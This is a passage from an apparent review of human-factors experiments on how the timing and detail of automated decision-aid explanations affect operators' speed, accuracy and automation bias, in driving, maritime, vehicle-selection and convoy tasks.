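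Twenty-one drivers watched videos of these requests while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The request appeared seven seconds before a possible collision. In one version, all three parts appeared immediately. In the other, "what" appeared at the start, "why" after 1.5 seconds and "how" after 3 seconds, and each part stayed on the screen. The graphics were either still or moving. The moving graphics had pulsing icons, text that changed colour and a flowing line for the recommended path.

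With still graphics, drivers first looked at the message after 0.3 seconds on average when it appeared in stages, and after 1.5 seconds when it appeared all at once. They also rated the car's intentions as clearer with the staged message, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0. With moving graphics, staging made no significant difference to either result. Overall, drivers did not look at moving graphics sooner than still ones, and their eyes stayed longer on each point they looked at.

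Drivers looked at the message 3.2 times when it appeared in stages, compared with 6.5 times when it did not. Chen and colleagues warn that this may partly be because there was less to look at in the first three seconds. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that the staged message was easier to read.

The drivers only watched, so the experiment does not show whether staging would help them take over sooner. Staging also delays the recommended manoeuvre. Suppose each part of the message takes one second to read. With the staged message, a driver cannot finish reading the manoeuvre until four seconds have passed. With the complete message, a driver who first looks after 1.5 seconds finishes after 4.5 seconds if they read everything in order, or after 2.5 if they go straight to the manoeuvre. Staging would then help drivers who need the whole message but slow those who need only the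 manoeuvre.

The "why" part was also closer to detection information than to analysis, since the car had sensed the broken-down vehicle. Drivers might take much longer over a reason they had to evaluate, so a 1.5-second stage might be too short.

### Explaining before or after the event

Designers could also move much of the explanation out of the critical moment. Operators would learn how the system works during training and planning, act on a short display during the event, and review the system's reasons afterwards.

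Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend preparing good routines in advance, because people under time pressure attend to fewer cues and rely more on rules of thumb. One kind of routine is the "play", a pattern of coordinated activity that a team agrees on beforehand, as a sports team does. The team rehearses its plays in realistic scenarios and discusses its performance in debriefings.

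On the supervised ship described earlier, a play might be "give way to starboard, then return to the original course". During training, the supervisor would learn when the system chooses this play, what it checks first and what usually goes wrong. At sea, the display could show the play's name and the planned track. The supervisor would recognize the plan instead of having to read the reasons for a new one, and would spend the remaining time checking whether it fits the situation.

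The idea is reasonable, but Neerincx and colleagues base their guidelines on earlier literature and expert workshops, not on an experiment that measured how much time such preparation saves. Their guidelines also leave room for information during the event. They include adapting the amount of information to the situation and building explanations into the work so that they take little extra effort.

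Preparation cannot cover facts specific to the current situation. A student can learn in training that the Recommender sometimes leaves out a hazard, but only a display for the current mission can show that it has left out a particular thunderstorm. Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked both kinds of information. They could have learned in training what MCAS was for, but not that it was pushing the nose down at that moment because of a faulty sensor.

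Routines also work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A supervisor who recognizes a familiar play may be slow to notice that one vessel is behaving in a way the play doesn't allow for. What operators have learned may also stop being true if an update changes how the system ranks risks.

A review after the event can only improve later decisions, so it is useful for frequent, recoverable mistakes but much less useful for an accident that happens once. The feedback after each Recommender mission was a very short review of this kind, but nobody has separated its effect on decision time from the effect of practice.

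### What six seconds of preview do to the clock

In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two 2025 experiments, each mission began with the six-second preview of weights and hazards described earlier. The preview also showed whether the mission was high-risk or low-risk, but not the vehicles' scores. Students then rated the mission's difficulty and either chose a display or confirmed the one assigned to them. The scores and advice appeared only after that, and students had up to 24 seconds to decide.

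The second experiment had no preview. Everything appeared at once, and students had up to 30 seconds. When they had a choice, they started with the leaner display and could click for the fuller one at any point.

Students had about the same time to study a mission in both experiments (6 plus 24 seconds in the first, 30 in the second), but the decision times don't cover the same work. Suppose a student needs 5 seconds to find the relevant hazards and 10 seconds for everything else. If the clock starts when the advice appears, the recorded decision time is 10 seconds in the first experiment and 15 in the second, although the student worked equally long in both. Time spent deciding whether to open the fuller display also falls before the decision phase in the first experiment but within the timed mission in the second.

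The preview probably reduced searching more than arithmetic, because students could see which hazards lay on each vehicle's path but could not calculate the result without the scores. The fuller display should still have saved them some work once the decision phase began, so the preview may not fully explain why that display brought no significant time saving. Tatasciore and colleagues also point to the random order of the two fixed displays, which gave students less chance to develop an efficient way of using either.

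### Letting operators choose the display

The researchers expected choice to help because people who ask for information presumably think it is worth reading and may read it more carefully. Every student used the leaner display, the fuller one, and a setup that let them choose between the two.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Time to decide | Up to 24 s, after a 6 s preview | Up to 30 s, no preview |
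| When students chose | Before seeing the advice | At any time during the mission |
| Missions with the fuller display chosen | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Decision time, fixed fuller compared with fixed leaner | No significant difference | Faster (d = 0.27) |
| Decision time, choice compared with either fixed display | No significant difference | No significant difference |

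Across both experiments, students chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, which is low given that the display appeared without delay and added little clutter. In the first experiment, they chose it more often when a mission looked hard. They had rated the missions on which they chose it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for those on which they kept the leaner display.

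The size of the penalty for a mistake did not significantly affect which display students chose. They knew that a wrong decision would reduce their bonus more on a high-risk mission, but they chose the fuller display on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones. The possible loss may have been too small to feel like much of a risk, though Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this because the same method had led people to check advice more in an earlier experiment.

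As in the pooled results, students accepted more good advice with the fixed fuller display (92 per cent compared with 88 in the first experiment), but they did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad in either experiment. When given a choice, they accepted 91 per cent of good advice and were again no better at telling it from bad. The faster decisions in the second experiment were therefore not clearly more accurate, and having a choice improved neither speed nor accuracy.

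Part of the reason may be that students with a choice used the fuller display on only 43 per cent of missions in the second experiment. If it saved them time only on those missions, the expected effect would be about 43 per cent of the fixed display's, or a d of roughly 0.12. An experiment with 88 people would detect an effect that small only about one time in five. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit of choice, but it could easily have missed a small one.

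Students may also have chosen badly. In the first experiment they had to decide whether to see the calculation before they saw the advice, so they could not base that decision on whether a recommendation looked suspicious. A mission can look easy because one score carries 80 per cent of the weight, but the Recommender can still miss the one hazard that affects that score. Comparing each student's results with and without the fuller display would not show whether they chose badly, because students tended to choose it for missions they found hard.

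Having a choice may increase workload. In the first experiment, students reported more workload after the missions with a choice than after those without. There was no such increase in the second experiment, where students rated their workload after every mission. In that experiment, they trusted the Recommender slightly more with a choice than with the fixed leaner display (d = 0.24).

### On request or in a fixed order

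An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation with several vehicles to compare displays that made people step through an explanation in a fixed order with displays that let them request the information they needed. Letting people request information increased trust and maintained or sometimes improved performance. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could make requests decided faster, with similar accuracy, and asked for the fuller information on 68 per cent of trials.

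The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Vered and colleagues compared information on request with a compulsory sequence, in which even a person who needed only the last item had to go through the others first. Tatasciore and colleagues compared choice with displays that showed everything immediately, so students could ignore whatever they didn't need. Vered and colleagues' experiment shows that forcing people through an explanation wastes time, but not that people decide faster when they have to ask for information than when it is already on the screen.

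The difference matters more for speech because a listener cannot skip ahead. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon had 30 people use a driving simulator with a talking robot. In one drive, the robot explained what was happening and why. In the other, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more up to twice.

Drivers felt that the robot responded faster when it waited for their questions. This was their impression of the robot's speed rather than a measure of their own, and they all used this version second, when they already knew the simulator. In both versions, drivers whose robot always gave accurate information took over faster than those whose robot was sometimes wrong. Letting drivers ask for reasons may save them listening time, but they still need reliable information.

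### Advice for designers

Information that a supervisor must compare with the evidence should appear beside that evidence. On the ship's radar screen, this includes the planned track and the marks showing which vessels limit the turn. Familiar symbols are a good choice for these if they don't cover other vessels. Explanations with no obvious symbol need a few words. A still display is a safer starting point than a constantly moving one.

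Training can cover what the colours mean, how the system ranks risks and which mistakes it tends to make. The screen still has to show what is specific to the current encounter, including which vessels the system has taken into account. If a supervisor has only seconds to act, the screen should not delay the recommended action until the explanation is ready. A designer who wants to show the message in stages should first test it with people who actually take control, because the eye-tracking results do not show how soon they would act.

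An interface can offer longer reasoning on request and let supervisors open any part directly instead of going through a fixed sequence. But supervisors should not have to request the information they need to catch a serious mistake. The students asked for more information when a mission looked hard, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, and the system's worst mistake may come in a situation that looks easy.

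Anyone testing such a display should start timing when the first useful information appears, and separately record how long people spend on the preview, on requesting more information and on deciding. Otherwise a design can appear to save time when it has only moved work to before the timing starts.

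## Is a faster response a better one?

A faster response is better only if the decision is at least as good, which can't be judged from decision times alone. Operators may speed up because a display saves them work, or because they have stopped checking what the system proposes. In one simulated convoy mission, participants decided sooner but performed worse when the display added ambiguous information. The Australian vehicle experiments are more encouraging, but while decisions were faster, detection of bad advice did not improve.

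### The speed-accuracy trade-off

Most judgements improve with more evidence, which takes time to gather. People who stop early save time but make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A display that shortens decision times may therefore only have led people to stop earlier. If they are faster and at least as accurate, the display has probably made the task easier.

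Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, studied a task in which people choose when to stop. The 126 participants saw a simplified radar screen with six other ships, one of them hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants moved their own ship one step at a time and watched which others reacted. Each ship strayed from its pattern on about a quarter of its moves, so one or two reactions proved little. Participants had to take at least five steps and could take up to 35 before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

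Participants who took more steps were more accurate (r = 0.47), and the number of steps was associated with about 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy. This correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show how much any one person would gain by taking more steps. Careful people may take more steps and also watch the screen more closely, which could itself make them more accurate.

In the middle part of the experiment, an aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile, starting at the sixth step. Participants then took 15.9 steps on average, compared with 20.0 without the aid, and their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75 per cent. The aid had therefore improved the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy fell below its original level when the experimenters removed the aid.

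Half of the participants also received a one-sentence explanation stating how many of the recent moves fitted the suspected behaviour. Participants took 16.5 steps to decide with the explanation and 15.1 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.24). A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported test, runs from about one step fewer with the explanation to almost four more. The experiment gives no good evidence that the explanation delayed the decision, but it doesn't rule out a modest delay.

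Participants seem to have read the explanation, since the step on which it appeared took 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the step before. But it did not make them significantly more accurate. Patton and colleagues suggest that it may have been redundant, because participants who picked the right ship also identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the explanation. They also suggest that tracking six moving ships left participants little capacity to use it.

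### Faster because the operator stops checking

In an invented example, a system makes 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. When the operator checks a proposal, the decision takes 15 seconds, and the operator accepts 90 per cent of the good proposals and rejects 80 per cent of the bad ones. Without checking, the operator takes 5 seconds per proposal and accepts them all. With a lean display, the operator checks every proposal. A fuller display looks so thorough that the operator checks only one in four, chosen at random, and those checks are no faster or better than before.

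| | Lean display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals checked | 100 | 25 |
| Average decision time | 15 s | 7.5 s |
| Average time for correct decisions | 15 s | 7.7 s |
| Correct acceptances | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Correct rejections | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All correct decisions | 88 | 82 |

The fuller display halves the average decision time, but only because the operator checks less. Timing only correct decisions, as the Recommender experiments do, would not reveal this problem, because most of the unchecked decisions are correct. Overall accuracy might not reveal it either. If the system were right 90 per cent of the time, the fuller display would raise the share of correct decisions from 89 per cent to just under 90, even though the operator would catch only one bad proposal in five.

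Correct acceptances and correct rejections therefore have to be read together. Signal detection theory combines them into two measures. Sensitivity (d′) is how well people tell good advice from bad, and response bias (c) is how inclined they are to accept advice regardless of its quality. If H is the share of good proposals that people accept, F is the share of bad proposals that they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then:

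**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

In the example, d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.1, so the operator is worse at telling good proposals from bad. The value of c falls from −0.2 to −1.4, which means the operator has a stronger tendency to agree.

The shifts in real experiments are much smaller. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two 2025 experiments, c went from −0.30 with the leaner display to −0.48 with the fuller one, but neither sensitivity nor decision time changed significantly. People can therefore agree more readily without deciding faster.

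A common explanation for excessive agreement is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. This bias can speed up responses because accepting advice takes less time than testing it. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports the real case closest to the worked example. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator but lost money for doing so. When a mistake would cost them more, they checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice. Risky decisions also took longer. Greater transparency eliminated this extra time, but it also reduced checking and did not improve accuracy.

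Less use of the calculator is not enough to show automation bias. Participants may have used it less because they trusted the aid too much, or because the fuller display had made it unnecessary. If they trusted the aid too much, they should have caught fewer of its errors on risky missions, whereas if the display had replaced the calculator, they should have caught about as many as before, in less time.

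A shortcut can also lead people to reject advice too often. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots handling aircraft icing saw an aid's confidence level for its current advice. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who only knew the aid's overall reliability. But many reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right. This rule is quick to apply and catches many errors, so an experimenter who counted only correct rejections would overrate it.

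### Ambiguous information in the convoy experiments

The convoy experiments suggest that more information does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), participants supervised three vehicles travelling through a simulated area and accepted or rejected route changes suggested by an agent called RoboLeader. Each participant used one of the three displays described earlier. The medium display gave a brief reason for each suggestion, and the fullest also gave the time of the report behind it.

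Participants can easily see how old a report is, but using that information is hard. If fog covered the road an hour ago, they have to guess whether it is still there, without help from the display.

In one experiment, participants had information only about events on their current route. Showing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent without increasing response time or workload. But adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again. Their performance fell, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

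In the other experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, so they could judge the suggestion for themselves. The agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency. With the ambiguous information, however, participants performed worse and decided faster, which Wright interprets as a sign of complacency. This was the only experiment in which shorter decision times were part of the evidence for complacency.

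The interpretation is plausible because it fits both the shorter response times and the fall in performance. People who cannot resolve an ambiguity may stop trying and follow the suggestion, which takes less time than weighing the reasons. Shorter times alone could also mean that participants found the display especially clear, but the fall in performance makes that unlikely.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army report on the same experiments, reports decision times more informatively. It separates the times for correctly rejecting the agent's bad advice from those for incorrectly accepting it. Doing the same in the worked example would reveal the missing checks. Correct rejections take 15 seconds with either display, while incorrect acceptances take 15 seconds with the lean display and 5.6 on average with the fuller one. Very quick acceptances of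 bad advice suggest that the operator did not look for the mistake, while slow ones suggest that the operator looked but missed it, which calls for a different remedy.

Wright also compared the two experiments and found that participants who had information about both routes rejected more of the agent's suggestions, regardless of how much of its reasoning the display showed. With the medium display, the amount of route information made no difference to complacency. Independent evidence about the alternative route may therefore reduce the harm of a confusing explanation, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

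### Deadlines and competing tasks

In theory, a fuller display could be most useful under a deadline. If it shortens a check from 15 seconds to 11, an operator with 25 seconds can finish the check with or without it, but an operator with only 12 seconds would have to guess without it.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, an Australian experiment, did not find such an advantage. Participants assigned vehicles to missions with the Recommender's advice and had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. The fuller display made them more accurate overall, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

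The fuller display could still have helped under pressure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a short deadline lowers accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent with the lean display and from 90 to 80 per cent with the fuller one. The fuller display raises accuracy by five points at either speed, and the deadline lowers it by ten points with either display. To offset the pressure, the fuller display would have had to reduce that ten-point loss.

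The experimenters set the decision times, so this experiment can't show whether the display would have made people faster. It does show that people need enough time to benefit fully from the advice. Many participants would probably have needed more than 12 seconds for a thorough check, and the fuller display gave them more to read. In the 2024 experiment, which had a similar task and a 25-second limit, correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average even with the full display.

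Competing tasks limit checking differently because the operator may have enough time but must use some of it for other work. In the 2023 experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, participants chose vehicles while doing other tasks that were not automated. The fuller display again improved accuracy but did not offset the negative effect of the added demand. It did not slow decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in both this experiment and the one on time pressure, accuracy improved mainly because participants accepted more good advice, as in the pooled results.

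These findings cast doubt on whether an explanation will help an overloaded operator. An operator under pressure has the most to gain from a display that saves work but the least capacity to read it. The benefit may also vary between people. Tatasciore and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the fuller display most helped people who were good at focusing on relevant information and ignoring distractions. An average over all participants could hide a group that gained little.

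### Explanations from decision aids at sea and in image search

Deadlines matter more when the situation gets worse while the operator thinks. The map in the Recommender task does not change, so a choice made after 20 seconds is worth as much as the same choice after 10. At sea, the other ship keeps approaching, so a slower choice leaves less time to avoid it.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) tested this kind of task with students and an aid called Caskade, which advised them how to avoid another ship. The advice appeared 16 seconds into each scenario, and participants then had 8 seconds to pause the scenario and turn. Caskade's advice on which way to turn was right 87.5 per cent of the time.

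An earlier experiment with a similar aid showed that people can do worse when they overrule good advice. Participants followed the aid only 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time, and the ships passed more than twice as far apart when they followed it. They were especially reluctant to turn left, because the rules of navigation favour turning right and passing behind the other ship. The researchers then changed the aid to take these rules into account and told participants this before they began. In the new experiment, participants followed the advice more often and kept a safer distance.

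The result suggests that an explanation given before the task can help when people have little time to read one during it. But the researchers changed the aid's method as well as the instructions, and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment. The new advice may have been easier to accept even without the explanation.

In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. The Australian experiment with confidence labels also found no overall gain. Decision times cannot be compared between the two, because the maritime experiment gave people a fixed period to act and its main results were how often they followed the advice and how far apart the ships passed.

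Research on AI in medical imaging raises a similar concern about accuracy. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson on computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers on a mammogram. More transparency made people's decisions worse in a visual search task. Likewise, in the vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, a fuller display made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

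The similarity is limited, because searching an image doesn't involve the kind of arithmetic that the Recommender's graphs saved. An explanation may still direct attention to the right place, or away from something the software missed. Nuclear operators, by contrast, may have to notice that something is wrong before any advice arrives. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju think the variety of tasks and task setups in research on decisions with AI has made the findings harder to interpret. A time saving in one of these tasks is weak evidence for a saving in another, though in all of them it matters whether people still catch the system's mistakes.

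### When is slow checking worth the time?

A slower response can be a good sign, since checking is often exactly what a supervisor is there to do. Whether it is worth the time depends on what the check prevents and what it costs:

**Value of checking = cost of bad plans avoided − cost of good plans rejected − cost of delay**

The operator in the worked example has 80 good proposals and 20 bad ones. Compared with accepting everything, checking every proposal catches 16 bad plans but also leads the operator to reject 8 good ones. If a bad plan wastes ten minutes and a needless rejection wastes two, checking saves 160 minutes on bad plans and loses 16 on good ones. The extra 10 seconds per proposal add up to about 17 minutes, so checking still saves about 127 minutes overall.

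Checking is less useful when the system is more reliable than the person. In the hostile-ship experiment, the aid was right 87 per cent of the time, while participants using it were right only 75 per cent of the time. The rates that Patton and colleagues report imply that participants overruled the aid in about 13 of every 100 trials with it, and that it had been right in about nine of those. Participants would have picked the hostile ship more often if they had always followed the aid.

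More careful participants still did better in that experiment, but not entirely because of their own checking. Waiting longer also gave them better advice, because the aid became more accurate with each step as it had more movements to analyse. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at 94 per cent after about 24 steps.

Checking even a very reliable system can be worthwhile if bad acceptances do more harm than needless rejections. Suppose the system in the worked example is right 90 per cent of the time. Checking all 100 proposals prevents eight bad acceptances but causes nine needless rejections, so the operator makes one more mistake overall. Ignoring the delay, checking is still better if a bad acceptance is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless rejection. At sea the difference in harm is far larger, because a bad acceptance might cause a collision and a needless rejection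 a short detour.

Asking people to slow down does not reliably make them check better, because extra time helps only if they spend it on evidence that could reveal a mistake. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants received feedback when their trust in the system was inappropriate. The feedback was to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not improve their accuracy. A fuller display improved accuracy and also shortened decision times.

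Checking an aid's advice is not worthwhile if the operator cannot finish in time to act. Caskade's users had 8 seconds, so an operator who needed 15 seconds for a check would run out of time before learning whether the advice was right. Starting the check could be worse than accepting the advice at once, because the operator might miss the chance to turn. A quicker partial check is useful only if it covers the mistake that matters most, such as overlooking a ship.

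Some deadlines are less strict. If waiting only makes the manoeuvre a little less efficient, the operator can weigh a few seconds of delay against the risk of a collision. The operator may also be able to postpone the deadline, for example by slowing the ship, and finish the check before committing to a turn.
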